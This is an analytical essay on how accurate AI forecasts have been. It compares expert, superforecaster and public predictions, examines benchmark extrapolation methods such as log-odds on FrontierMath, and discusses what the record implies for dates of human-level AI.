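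Sceptics can also have good records on questions they chose. Gary Marcus, in *Six or seven predictions for AI 2026*, counts 16 of his 17 "high confidence" predictions for 2025 as correct. He also claims that agents didn't prove reliable that year, but he gives no threshold for reliability. His first prediction for 2026 is that AGI won't arrive, and anyone who expects it in the 2030s would agree. Getting such forecasts right doesn't show whether the forecaster would have predicted FrontierMath scores any better than LEAP's experts did.

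### Which groups did better

The most reliable finding is that a group's median forecast is more accurate than most of its members' forecasts. In the XPT, the improvement was about one standard deviation, more than five times the gap between the most and least accurate groups of participants. The finding also agrees with many earlier studies of forecasting.

The public expects slower progress than experts do. Its median forecast for FrontierMath in 2030 was 50%, against the experts' 75%, and a gap that size is very unlikely to be due to chance with samples this large. XPT's comparison group of educated members of the public was also far less accurate on the 38 questions. Most of LEAP's public panel had taken part in earlier studies, so ordinary Americans may differ from experts even more.

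The gap between experts and superforecasters is less certain. The experts were more accurate on all four of XPT's AI questions, but if each pair of results has a correlation of 0.5, four questions amount to only 1.6 independent tests. Steinhardt's contest partly repeats these tests, since it also used MATH and MMLU in the same years.

By 2026 the gap between superforecasters and experts had closed, and on some questions it had reversed. Superforecasters' median date for an 80% time horizon of eight hours was 2028, two years earlier than the experts' median. Between mid-2025 and spring 2026, superforecasters also raised their expectations of AI's effect on society about twice as much as experts did. Superforecasters were skilled at geopolitical questions but may have started with too little knowledge of AI and then learned quickly. Whatever the explanation, the 2022 results are no longer a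 good reason to trust experts over superforecasters.

LEAP's computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy specialists gave similar forecasts, and the few differences between groups were rarely statistically significant. In the AI Digest survey, people who expected human-level AI by 2030 scored slightly worse on their benchmark forecasts than people who expected it later, but that difference could easily be due to chance.

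More surprisingly, AI Digest's readers, a fairly junior group recruited through a newsletter, did better on FrontierMath than some of the most eminent people in the field, who were surveyed by LEAP. The readers predicted a score of 40% by the end of 2025. Todd joined LEAP more than six months later and predicted 32% for the end of 2026, which was higher than most of that panel.

One year's results are not enough to conclude that enthusiasts are better forecasters. People who answer a survey on a site about rapid AI progress mostly expect it, and progress in 2025 was rapid. In a slow year, the same people would have scored worse than LEAP's panel. Because all the benchmarks depend on the same few companies' models, even many results from one year may be close to a single test of whether someone expected AI to speed up.

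### Benchmarks and effects in the world

Forecasters in the AI Digest survey predicted benchmark scores more accurately than revenue or public concern. Epoch AI thinks one reason is that the forecasters had better benchmark data to extrapolate. Benchmarks have a published history of scores on one scale, whereas there were only a few revenue figures, and measured public concern had barely changed.

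AI's effects on the world also depend on decisions that have little to do with a model's ability. A company has to buy the software, change how its staff work and decide who is responsible for mistakes. Todd and most LEAP panellists expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now, and Todd finds that they were right, even though they greatly underestimated the models' abilities. But revenue beat even the forecasts of people who expected very fast progress, so slow adoption can't be the full explanation.

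Epoch AI also points out that RE-Bench problems are clean, give quick feedback and involve one job at a time, while real AI research involves enormous programs and many jobs at once. A system can therefore match a good engineer on the benchmark and still be unable to replace one.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), Naam tries to measure this difference with data that OpenAI and Google have published about AI's use in their own research. At an 80% success rate, time horizons estimated from benchmark scores were 33 times as long as those OpenAI found in its internal work and 41 times as long as Google's. Time horizons on the *AI 2027* trajectory were more than 110 times as long as either company's. Part of this gap arises because the figures measure different things. The benchmark figures are extrapolations, and a company's internal tasks may need background that no test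 supplies.

A factor of 33 is about five doublings. Cotra reports that METR's time horizons doubled a little less than twice a year between 2019 and 2025, so if real work followed the same curve with a delay, it would be two and a half to three years behind. Naam argues that it isn't following the same curve, because OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the benchmark trend predicts. Four months is a short time for judging a trend. But if Naam is right, the delay is getting longer, and forecasters can't predict dates for real work by adding a fixed number of years to benchmark dates.

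## What forecasters assumed would drive progress

Anyone who predicts when AI will reach a milestone has some idea, usually unstated, of what will drive the progress. Baum and colleagues asked the AGI-09 group about this. Respondents estimated when the milestones would be reached, both under existing conditions and assuming that research on general AI received $100 billion a year. They also judged which technical approaches would matter most.

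### Funding, breakthroughs and brains

AI Impacts reports that the hypothetical money moved the dates by only a few years, but also that a typo led some respondents to read "$1 billion" instead of "$100 billion." A small effect is less surprising for the smaller sum, so the result is a bit weaker than it looks. Still, the written comments leave little doubt about what most of the group thought.

Many respondents expected progress to come from theoretical breakthroughs by a few capable, dedicated researchers. One wrote that general AI "requires more theoretical study than real investment". Another thought researchers would build it using successive generations of tools, which would take time to mature even in a crash programme. Several expected funding of $100 billion a year to slow the field, because scholars would turn to administration and making money. Several also pointed to Japan's Fifth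 Generation project, a well-funded government effort of the 1980s that followed a single approach and failed. They preferred modest grants to many groups with different ideas.

*How Long Till Human-Level AI?* argues that these views were probably sincere, since the respondents would have gained most from the money. That seems fair, although a researcher who expects the money to go to a rival can also be sincerely sceptical. Many respondents feared that funders would choose badly.

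Respondents strongly favoured designs that combine several technical methods. The questionnaire also listed seven specific approaches, including probability theory, neural networks, evolutionary learning and a large hand-coded store of knowledge. No more than a few people strongly supported any one of these, and probability theory got the most support.

In the 2011 Oxford poll, Sandberg and Bostrom asked how closely the first human-level AI would resemble a brain. Of the 32 people who answered, eight expected something extremely close to biology, such as a brain emulation. Twelve expected a design substantially inspired by the brain, and twelve expected one as different from a brain as a plane is from a bird. Only a minority expected a copy of the brain, but a quarter of the group is a large share given that the technology still doesn't exist.

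Such assumptions affect the dates people give. A forecaster waiting for an unknown idea has nothing to measure and can do little better than pick a round number of decades. One waiting for brain emulation should expect most human abilities to arrive together, once scanners and computers are good enough. Neither forecaster has much reason to expect machines to write good essays years before they can fold a shirt.

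### Computing power and data

Progress came from training neural networks with far more computing power and data. Training AlexNet, the image-recognition network that revived interest in neural networks in 2012, took about 5 × 10^17 arithmetic operations. By outside estimates, GPT-4 took about 2 × 10^25 in 2023, some 40 million times as many. That is a little over a fivefold increase each year, slightly above the usual estimate of four- to fivefold for leading models since 2010.

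Training datasets also grew. AlexNet learned from 1.2 million labelled images, while Meta trained LLaMa-3.1-405B on about 15 trillion tokens (words or fragments of words).

The supply of chips is still growing fast. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, Broadcom doubled the computing power it shipped in TPUs, the AI chips it makes with Google, between the second and third quarters of 2026. The third quarter's chips had the computing power of two million Nvidia H100s, which companies used to train many of the models of 2023 to 2025. At 40% of their top speed, that many H100s could repeat GPT-4's training in about seven hours.

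Spending has passed the sum that respondents to the AGI-09 survey were asked to imagine, about $150 billion in today's money. In 2025 Amazon, Microsoft, Meta and Google's parent company together spent more than $350 billion on buildings and equipment, much of it for AI data centres. A large part of that equipment runs finished models for customers and isn't used for research. But by Todd's count, OpenAI and Anthropic alone had revenue of $100 billion a year by July 2026, so customers now pay them roughly the survey's hypothetical sum.

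Epoch AI's current view is that exponentially larger investments and inputs can produce large advances in performance. Most of the AGI-09 group believed nearly the opposite.

### Whether money would have worked in 2010

A defender of the AGI-09 group could reply that the money followed new ideas. Three people at the University of Toronto built AlexNet and trained it on two gaming graphics cards in under a week. Eight researchers, most of them at Google, introduced the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, in 2017. Both look like breakthroughs by a few capable people. Nobody could have told an investor how much another billion dollars would improve a language model until 2020, when researchers at OpenAI showed that a model's errors fall smoothly as its size, data and computing power increase.

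A rough calculation supports this reply. In 2010 a $500 graphics card could do about 1.3 trillion operations a second. At 30% of that speed, 1.6 million cards could have done as many operations in a year as GPT-4's training took. The cards would have cost about $800 million, and even with buildings, servers and electricity the total would have been a small part of $100 billion. The calculation ignores memory and networking, which would have been serious obstacles. The money could probably have paid for enough computation, but nobody in 2010 knew what program to run to train such a model.

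The reply is weaker as a defence of the dates. Researchers already had neural networks and the basic method for training them in the 1980s, but they lacked, among other things, the computing power to see how well these worked. With heavy funding, they might have found out a few years sooner. But funders would have asked experts for advice, and few of the experts at AGI-09 favoured neural networks.

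We can't score this forecast because the funding never came, and the group may have been right that $100 billion would have achieved little in 2010. But they wrongly assumed that money would always have little effect on progress. Once researchers had a method that improved predictably with scale, good results attracted money, which paid for larger models with better results.

### Extending a line

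When progress depends on inputs that grow steadily, a forecaster can extrapolate the trend by plotting past results and continuing the line. In the XPT, this method did better than the judgment of experts and superforecasters across all subjects combined. Russell and Norvig's 1995 chess forecast is the standard example of its success in AI, but Gruetzemacher and colleagues treat it as an exception among mostly failed attempts.

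Chess suited the method unusually well. Ratings depend on results against other rated players, so a programmer could compare the programs of 1965 and 1995 on one scale, and Kasparov's rating was the level to reach. Programs improved largely because faster computers let them search further ahead, and computers got faster at a regular pace. This pace, known as Moore's law, was partly a target that companies worked to meet. Gruetzemacher and colleagues note that the semiconductor industry had adopted it in its official plans.

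Getting the exact year also took some luck. Kasparov beat Deep Blue 4–2 in 1996 and lost the 1997 rematch by a single point.

A stable rating scale doesn't make forecasts reliable if the method changes. Go players have ratings too, but Coulom's estimate of ten years was wrong because neural networks made programs improve much faster than tree search had.

Most milestones have no scale for measuring progress. Nobody has yearly scores for Nobel-quality science, and there is no obvious way to score a half-folded shirt. One respondent to the Oxford poll said they would expect human-level AI within five years if they saw AI scores on a universal intelligence measure "of comparable quality to the extrapolatable chess data". No such measure existed in 2011, and researchers still don't agree on one.

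### Straightening an S-shaped curve

Benchmark scores cannot exceed 100%, so a straight line through them eventually predicts an impossible score. Scores usually follow an S-shape. They rise slowly while models can solve almost nothing, quickly while many problems are just within reach, and slowly again when only the hardest are left.

A standard model from educational testing, which Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) applies to AI, explains the shape. It gives the chance p that a system solves a problem as

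p = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

where θ is the system's ability, b is the problem's difficulty, and a is how sharply the problem separates strong systems from weak ones. Rearranging gives

ln(p / (1 − p)) = a(θ − b)

The left-hand side is the log-odds. If ability rises steadily, the log-odds rise in a straight line while p follows an S-curve. This is exact for a single problem and approximate for a benchmark whose problems vary in difficulty. Chess ratings use a similar idea, with a 400-point lead corresponding to odds of ten to one.

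A score of 50% has log-odds of 0, and each doubling of the odds adds about 0.69. Repeatedly doubling the odds from there gives scores of 67%, 80%, 89% and 94%. Near the bottom of the scale, doubling the odds almost doubles the score, which fits Todd's point about growth in low scores.

The published scores on FrontierMath look like a good example:

| Date | Best score | Gain per month (points) | Log-odds | Gain per month (log-odds) |
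|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2024 | 2% | – | −3.89 | – |
| End of 2025 | 41% | 3.3 | −0.36 | 0.29 |
| September 2026 | 94% | 5.9 | 2.75 | 0.35 |

Progress sped up by about 80% in 2026 when measured in percentage points, but by only 18% when measured in log-odds, so on the log-odds scale it was close to linear.

However, the scores don't all cover the same problems. The best model's 94% is on the corrected version from June 2026, when Epoch AI fixed 123 of the 300 problems in the main set and removed five others. If models had lost the point on every faulty problem, a perfect model would have scored only 57% on the old version. OpenAI reports 98% for GPT-6 Astra, but on a separate set of harder problems.

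Two models tested on both versions scored much higher on the corrected one. OpenAI's *Advancing science and math with GPT‑5.2* (2025) reported a score of 40.3% for GPT-5.2, which gets 67.4% on the corrected problems. GPT-5.4 Pro, the subject of Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*, went from about 50% to 82%. More than a third of the apparent rise in scores between the end of 2025 and September 2026 therefore came from repairs to the benchmark.

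Nobody seems to have retested the 2024 models. If they lost points to faulty problems at the same rate as GPT-5.2, their 2% score would become about 3.3%. The next table shows what a forecaster at the end of 2025 would have predicted for September 2026 by each method, using either set of figures.

| What stays constant | From 2% and 41% (published) | From 3.3% and 67.4% (corrected) |
|---|---|---|
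| The score | 41% | 67% |
| Points gained per month | 70% | 115% |
| Percentage growth per month | about 400% | about 640% |
| Log-odds gained per month | 91% | 98% |
| Actual result | 94% | 94% |

Log-odds give the best prediction in both columns, missing by three or four points. But on the corrected figures, the monthly gain in log-odds fell by about a third, from 0.34 in 2025 to 0.23 in 2026. Near the top of the scale, though, a few problems can change the log-odds a lot. At 94%, the best model had missed about 17 problems, and if eight of those problems still contained errors, most of the slowdown would disappear.

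The choice of starting figure can matter even more than the choice of method, because the line is based on only two earlier points. The table leaves out the score of about 25% that OpenAI announced for o3 in December 2024. A forecaster who took 25% as the score for the end of that year and 41% for the end of the next would have predicted only 55% for September 2026. There were reasons to leave o3 out. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* explains that OpenAI ran its own tests, used 180 problems rather than Epoch AI's 290, and may have used more computing power. In November 2025, Epoch AI also changed its own test to let models write ten times as much before answering.

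### The faster trend since 2024

The Epoch Capabilities Index avoids some of these problems by combining many benchmarks on one scale with no maximum. Epoch AI reports that the best score rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 a year afterwards, but warns that the figures from before 2023 are very uncertain. METR's time horizons also began to grow about 40% faster in October 2024.

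Epoch AI links the index's speedup to reasoning models, which write out many steps before answering, and to more training by trial and error. But OpenAI released an early version of o1, the first well-known reasoning model, in September 2024, five months after the index sped up. Either the estimated date of the speedup is imprecise or something else contributed.

In April 2026 Epoch AI tested whether the change was real by fitting eight kinds of curve to earlier results on four measures and checking how well each predicted later results. On three measures the best fit was a pair of lines, one for reasoning models and one for other models. The line for reasoning models started higher and rose two to three times as fast. The fourth measure, based on a coding benchmark that allows only five attempts and no outside tools, showed no change in pace.

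Forecasters in early 2025 had seen only a few months of the faster trend, and a short run of good results can easily be chance. Todd tended to choose a figure halfway between the old and new trends, which on the index would have meant expecting about 11.5 points a year. The best score was about 142 when OpenAI released the full o1 in December 2024. By September 2026, the old trend would have taken it to 156, the halfway figure to 162 and the new trend to 169. Lee reports an actual score of 166 in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, so the halfway forecast was only about four months' progress too low.

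An error of that size can look much worse on a single benchmark. If a forecaster in late 2024 had expected FrontierMath's log-odds to rise at 77% of their actual pace (the ratio of 11.5 to 15), the forecast for the end of 2025 would have been 23%, compared with a published result of 41%. A forecaster who also projected the gain in percentage points from the starting score of 2%, as Todd sometimes did, would have forecast an even lower score.

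In early 2025, progress was more likely to stay close to one of the two trends than to fall midway between them, because the new training methods would either keep working or stop producing gains. A forecaster who thought these outcomes equally likely should have given two separate clusters of dates. Averaging the trends is sensible when the truth could lie anywhere between them, but here it gave a pace that matched neither outcome and was bound to be too slow if the methods kept working.

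Knowing why progress had sped up helped forecasters, but it wasn't enough to get the numbers right. In March 2025 Todd predicted that four things would keep driving progress until 2028: training on more data, trial-and-error training, giving models longer to think, and building better software around them. All four have kept working so far, but several of Todd's figures for them were too low.

The new trend also leaves the pace of future progress uncertain. Epoch AI found that several accelerating curves fit the data about as well as the pair of straight lines, and those curves diverge quickly beyond the data. The three measures that sped up consist mostly of mathematics and programming, where computers can check answers automatically, which allows endless practice. For work that is harder to check, a forecast between the old trend and the new one may still be about right.

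## What the record says about dates for human-level AI

Human-level AI would have to do both work that computers can check, such as mathematics and programming, and work that they can't, so its date depends on much more than the trends in those two fields. It hasn't arrived, so nobody can measure how far off the forecasts are. People can only look at how the forecast dates have moved and ask what forecasters' mistakes about smaller milestones imply for this one.

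### How the survey dates moved

In most polls between 2009 and 2013, respondents gave human-level AI an even chance of arriving by a date between 2040 and 2050. AI Impacts' *AI Timeline Surveys* (2015), which the group updated until 2024, lists the later surveys of AI researchers.

| Survey | Answers | What machines had to do | 50% date |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESPAI, 2016 | 352 | Every task better and more cheaply than human workers | 2061 |
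| Walsh's AI experts, 2017 | 200 | Most professions as well as a typical human | 2061 |
| Zhang and colleagues, 2019 | 296 | Over 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median paid worker | 2059 |
| ESPAI, 2022 | 461 | As in 2016 | 2060 |
| ESPAI, 2023 | 1,714 | As in 2016 | 2047 |

The expected date for HLMI barely moved in the six years between the first two ESPAI rounds. AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* (2022) reports that the expected wait shrank from 45 years to 37, only a little more than the time that had passed. Researchers' forecasts for HLMI were steadier than their forecasts for smaller tasks, most of which slipped in the same period. These answers don't fit Platt's law, under which the wait stays at about 30 years.

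Some definitions in the table are more demanding than others. A machine could carry out most professions as well as a typical person long before it could do every task better and more cheaply. Yet all the dates given before 2023 are within two years of each other. Differences between the samples may have hidden an effect of the definitions, but many respondents probably answered a general question about very capable AI and paid little attention to the exact standard.

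The 2023 date for HLMI was 13 years earlier than the 2022 date. Grace and colleagues compared respondents who had named a year and found that chance was very unlikely to explain the change. Dates for the 32 smaller tasks moved by only one year on average, but researchers seem to have shortened near and distant waits in roughly the same proportion after ChatGPT. The expected wait for HLMI fell from 37 years to 24, or by about a third. If respondents in 2022 thought a task was seven years away and the 2023 group put it one year earlier, its wait fell to just under five years, which is also about a third.

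### The effect of wording

Grace and colleagues also asked about the full automation of labour, the point at which people could build machines to do any occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. Fewer respondents answered this question (774 in 2023).

| ESPAI round | 50% date for HLMI | 50% date for full automation of labour | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 years |
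| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |

An occupation is roughly a set of tasks. Once machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, they should be able to do every occupation too, so full automation can hardly come decades after HLMI. Yet in every round, the respondents put full automation at least 69 years after HLMI. Different people answered the two questions, so no one necessarily contradicted themselves, but both groups came from the same field and their typical answers can't both be right.

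Grace and colleagues don't know what causes the gap. One difference is that only the HLMI question included the assumption that science would continue without major disruption. Another is that, before answering the question about full automation, respondents had to estimate when machines could take over four occupations (truck driver, surgeon, retail salesperson and AI researcher) and name an occupation they expected to be among the last that machines could take over.

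The warm-up questions seem the more likely cause. A standard that covers everything is met only when AI can handle the hardest case, and respondents who have just named a hard case will have it in mind. Those who read only "every task" may picture typical tasks. If so, the full-automation dates reflect more careful thought, and researchers who thought longer about HLMI might give a date later than 2047.

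On the other hand, picturing a surgeon may lead people to think about hospital rules and nervous patients, although both questions included the instruction to "think feasibility, not adoption". *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* makes the same mistake when it describes the full-automation estimate as requiring economic deployment as well as capability.

The two groups disagreed much less about the earliest plausible date. In 2023 they gave HLMI a 10% chance by 2027 and full automation a 10% chance by 2037. Most of the disagreement is therefore about how long the last and hardest work will take to automate.

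The same survey gives a third estimate, based on how far respondents said their own area of AI had come towards human level since they started working in it. Extending that rate of progress gave a median projection of 19 years, against 24 for HLMI and 93 for full automation. Starting around 2012, the economist Robin Hanson informally asked about ten AI experts a similar question. Nearly all of those whose area was still short of human level said it had come less than 10% of the way in 20 years. At that rate, the whole distance would take more than 200 years.

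Summaries usually give only the HLMI date. AI Impacts admitted in 2022 that leaving out the full-automation answers biased its headline figure. Adamczewski suggests combining the two questions and reporting a range. For the 2023 survey, this gives a 20% chance by 2048 that automating all tasks or occupations will be feasible, and an 80% chance by 2103. Most reports of that survey give about 2048 as the date for a 50% chance.

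### Forecasts at the end of 2026

By early 2026, prediction markets and models based on computing power had central dates in the 2030s, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*. Several prominent forecasters have since moved to much earlier dates. In November, Croxton (2026) reported in *‘I was seriously wrong’* that some experts thought superintelligent AI could arrive as soon as 2027.

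The AI Futures Project, whose members wrote *AI 2027*, has moved its dates both later and earlier. During the second half of 2025, Lifland's median for AI that beats top experts moved from 2033 to 2035. Then Kokotajlo's median for an automated coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, according to the project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). An automated coder is good enough that an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software.

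In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) moved their dates again in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. All of them now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, provided nobody deliberately slows development. They define this as the point at which a company would choose automated researchers alone over a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. In August, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of the group, had given this an even chance of happening by the end of 2028.

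Their main reason was a report in which METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate and guessed that AI caused roughly 80% of the speedup. Lifland and colleagues convert these figures into a 1.7-fold acceleration due to AI. In their most recent forecasts, less than three months old, even the most aggressive version of their model had put the chance of such a fast pace below 4%.

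The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel also changed his forecast that month. In "The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development" (November 2026), he expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. Earlier in the year, he would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. The speed of progress in mathematics was a major reason for the change.

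The researcher Ege Erdil expects a longer wait. In a debate Patel published as "AI researchers debate what we should do next" (November 2026), he gave about a 20% chance that, before 2029, an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves AI, would produce systems better than any human expert.

In the spring, before the main mathematical results of 2026, LEAP's panel answered a question about AGI. The Forecasting Research Institute defined AGI as a commercially available system that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour.

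| Forecaster | What AI has to do | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues | Outperform top experts at virtually all tasks | 35–65% before 2028 |
| Patel | Match the best experts in every field | by 2030 |
| Erdil | Full automation | median of 2040 |
| LEAP superforecasters | Meet the panel's definition of AGI | median of 2047, if before 2100 |
| LEAP experts | Meet the panel's definition of AGI | median of 2050, if before 2100 |

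LEAP's dates apply only if AGI arrives this century, which the median expert thought 80% likely, so the dates without that condition are later. The experts' conditional dates were 2050 for a 50% chance and 2065 for a 75% chance. An overall chance of 50% corresponds to a conditional chance of 62.5% (50% divided by 80%), which falls at about 2057 or 2058 on a straight line between those dates.

Erdil's forecast is cautious only compared with Patel's and Lifland's. Full automation in 2040 would come 76 years before the ESPAI respondents' date for it. Some of that gap may come from different definitions of full automation, but much of it clearly comes from three eventful years and a different choice of forecaster.

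### Moving the dates earlier

Todd's finding that almost everyone has underestimated AI suggests moving the usual dates for human-level AI earlier. Another reason to do so is that forecasters made some of their largest errors in mathematics and programming, and AI research depends heavily on both. If AI speeds up AI research, it will also bring forward tasks that AI can't do yet, so forecasters who predicted progress in mathematics too late would also be predicting almost everything else too late.

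Many AI researchers take this feedback seriously. ESPAI respondents considered an argument that, once AI does nearly all research and development, technological progress could become more than ten times as fast within five years. In both 2022 and 2023, the median respondent gave the argument about an even chance of being broadly correct.

The correction assumes that forecasters make similar errors about small milestones and about human-level AI. In 2023 respondents expected AI to take 27 years to solve a Millennium-type problem, and it took three. If the 24-year wait they expected for HLMI shrank in the same proportion, HLMI would have arrived in mid-2026, but it did not. In 2016 respondents expected a robot to fold laundry in 5.6 years, and it has taken about ten. If the wait for HLMI grew in that proportion, HLMI would arrive in 2066. The same method gives dates 40 years apart, depending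 on the milestone chosen.

Laundry is arguably the better guide to HLMI, because HLMI requires machines to be able to do every task, including the last one they master. Forecasters' average error therefore matters less than their error on the task that takes longest, which could well be physical work or work in which mistakes are dangerous. The early forecasts for driving, laundry and probably Lego were too optimistic, and only the robot race arrived about when researchers had expected.

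The mathematical surprise is also limited evidence about the respondents' HLMI date. Their median date for solving a Millennium-type problem was 2050, three years after their median for HLMI, so they apparently expected machines to outperform people at every task before solving such a problem. This isn't strictly a contradiction, since hardly any human workers can solve one either, but it means that the respondents weren't treating the problem as a step toward HLMI.

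Faster AI research could still bring forward the dates for the hardest tasks. METR's estimate is evidence that the speedup has begun, but it is imprecise and covers one company. METR wouldn't be surprised by an overall pace anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times the historical rate. If AI accounts for 80% of that speedup on a logarithmic scale, which reproduces the figure of 1.7, AI's own contribution is between 1.2 and 2.4. Ten years of progress at the historical rate would then take a little over eight years at a constant 1.2, or about four at 2.4.

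Those figures assume that the acceleration applies equally to all work. But a robot company still has to build machines and record people handling objects, and better AI researchers can only partly shorten that. The record gives good reason to expect earlier dates for work that resembles mathematics and programming, though it doesn't show how many years earlier. It is therefore more relevant to LEAP's definition of AGI, which leaves out physical work, than to HLMI.

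### The older record of overoptimism

A sceptic could reply that AI forecasters have been too early for much more of their history than they have been too late. After each run of striking results, people close to the work concluded that the rest of intelligence would soon follow, and they were wrong by decades. Recent forecasters were too cautious during a period of unusually fast progress, and forecasts could again prove too early when progress slows.

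Muehlhauser (2016), a review for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, collects early predictions. In 1957 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but it took 40. In 1962 the mathematician I. J. Good guessed that machines would be designing ever better machines by 1978. By 1970 he expected an "ultraintelligent machine" in about 1994, so the wait he predicted had grown from 16 years to 24.

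Armstrong and Sotala examined 95 dated predictions and found that experts and non-experts alike tended to place AI 15 to 25 years away. They found no evidence for the popular theory that people predict AI will arrive just before their own deaths. Drawing on research into biases, they argue that predicting when AI will arrive is a task that doesn't suit experts. That is plausible, since people usually become good at judging things when they quickly learn whether they were right, and these forecasters may have to wait decades.

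Muehlhauser agrees that optimism was common between 1956 and 1973, but thinks later writers have exaggerated it. In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky as promising a machine with average human intelligence within three to eight years. Minsky denied saying this, and the article contained other serious errors, including the wrong first name for Alan Turing. The AI boom of the early 1980s was mainly about commercial programs for narrow tasks, such as configuring computer orders.

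Early AI researchers as a group weren't especially optimistic either. In 1972 Donald Michie surveyed 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near AI. About 27% expected human-level AI within 20 years, 32% in 20 to 50 years, and 42% later than that. Grace (2015), in *Michie and overoptimism*, points out that their median estimate of 50 years was longer than the median in almost every later survey. The questionnaire seems to have offered only five options, so some who would have said 35 years may have had to choose 50.

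Published predictions are a poor sample of what researchers think, because people with exciting expectations are more likely to announce them. Grace counted only 11 other predictions from before 1980 in the collection that most analyses use. Muehlhauser found that about 70% of the individual forecasts in one such collection came from three sources: the earliest AI scientists, a close-knit group of futurists who emerged in the 1990s, and people whom the writer Alexander Kruel interviewed in 2011 and 2012. These groups may partly account for how often predictions say "15 to 25 years".

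Counting failed predictions of human-level AI is also misleading, because until it arrives, only forecasts that were too early can be marked wrong. If the true date is 2035, someone who said 2010 has already failed, while someone who said 2100 still looks reasonable. Every known failure would be too optimistic even if most forecasters had been far too cautious. Censoring has the opposite effect on small milestones, where it makes forecasters look too slow.

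Forecasts about tasks that machines have since done are fairer evidence. Simon was 30 years too early about chess, and Turing was about 25 years too early about the imitation game. Much more recently, carmakers were also too optimistic about driverless cars, so overoptimism isn't confined to the 1960s.

Adding years to today's dates on these grounds means assuming that today's forecasters are making the same mistake as early researchers. Those researchers had almost no measurements of progress, and most of their successors had become wary of bold predictions by the mid-1970s. By 2016, researchers' errors ran in both directions. The record supports the weaker claim that the direction of the error can change, so we can't assume that forecasters will keep predicting dates that are too late. It gives little reason to think that 2047 or 2050 is too early.

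### Milestones without general ability

Many early AI scientists believed that a machine that played great chess would have reached the core of human thought, according to a 1983 history that Muehlhauser quotes. Deep Blue played great chess without doing so. Programs later passed school exams, solved Winograd schemas and won short Turing tests without all the abilities that people had expected those tasks to require. One could conclude that passing more milestones will provide little evidence about when human-level AI will come.

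The argument is easiest to judge in terms of odds. How much a milestone should change someone's mind depends on how much likelier it is if human-level AI is close than if it isn't. Suppose a forecaster gives a 20% chance of human-level AI within ten years, which is odds of 1 to 4, and thinks a milestone ten times likelier if that is true. When a system reaches it, the odds become 10 to 4, or about 71%. If the forecaster then learns that a narrow program could have done it almost as easily, so that the ratio is really 1.2, the odds are only 1.2 to 4, or about 23%. (All these numbers are invented.)

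This reasoning assumes that systems will keep reaching milestones by narrow methods. The record supports that assumption well for Deep Blue, Pluribus and AlphaGo, each of which could play only one game, but less well since 2022. The same kind of model now holds conversations, passes exams, writes software and proves theorems, and it seems unlikely to rely on a separate trick for each. This breadth is evidence of general ability, even if no single milestone is.

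But nearly all of these achievements involve text or code, and in many of them a computer or an answer key can show whether the result is right, so one more mathematics benchmark would add very little evidence. A robot that cleaned unfamiliar homes for a month without help, or an AI that held an ordinary office job for a year, would be much better evidence because neither resembles what models have already done.

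LEAP's question avoids part of the problem because it covers performance across every mainly non-physical occupation instead of a proxy test. A narrow program could not easily meet that standard. But the standard would be very hard to check directly, so the surveyors ask whether more than half of the panellists will agree that AGI exists. Forecasters therefore have to predict the panel's opinion as well as the technology.

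### Widening the range

Perhaps forecasts of human-level AI contain so little information that people should keep the same central date but be less certain about it. Much of the evidence above supports this view. Researchers' answers differ by 69 years depending on the question, and Lifland and colleagues could not draw strong conclusions about why their model had been wrong.

It isn't clear that forecasters with a good record on short-range questions should be trusted more on long-range ones. In the XPT, forecasters' accuracy on short-range questions didn't correlate with their beliefs about long-range risk, so the best short-range forecasters had no distinctive view of the distant future for others to adopt.

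The XPT result isn't conclusive, however. It concerns beliefs about risk, which depend on much more than the date of human-level AI. Also, only four of the 38 resolved questions were about AI. On a set that small, luck accounts for much of the difference between forecasters' scores, which weakens any correlation between accuracy and beliefs about risk. A link may therefore exist even though nobody has yet demonstrated one.

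*Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* argues, more basically, that public evidence can't support many forecasts of AI capabilities. The November update by Lifland and colleagues illustrates the difficulty. Its largest source is an outside estimate of the pace of work inside one company. Two of its other methods extrapolate from Anthropic's figures for how much of its research AI has automated and from staff reports of how much AI helps them. The methods give dates that are close together, between February 2027 and mid-2028, but they are far from independent and few outsiders can check the figures.

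AI Digest's respondents gave 80% ranges for benchmark scores a year ahead, and about 80% of those ranges contained the result, so forecasts of that kind don't need wider ranges. The case for widening applies to forecasts that extrapolate from such scores to when AI could do all human work, for which nobody has a comparable record of accuracy.

It also assumes that the errors could go either way, which the record fairly clearly supports. Forecasters' dates have been decades too late for mathematics and decades too early for chess. But the published range for HLMI is already very wide. The 2023 respondents gave a 10% chance by 2027 and didn't reach 90% until 2186.

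Widening the range isn't neutral either, because HLMI can't arrive in the past, so some of the added spread must fall on the next few years. Suppose the wait from 2023 follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, on which each doubling counts equally, with a 10% chance of HLMI within four years and a 50% chance within 24, which roughly matches the survey. Making the curve 50% wider leaves the median at 2047 but doubles the chance of HLMI by 2027 to about 20%. It also raises the chance that HLMI doesn't arrive this century from about 20% to 29%. A government that distrusts the forecasts would therefore have more reason to prepare both for HLMI within a year or so and for HLMI not arriving in the lifetime of anyone now working.
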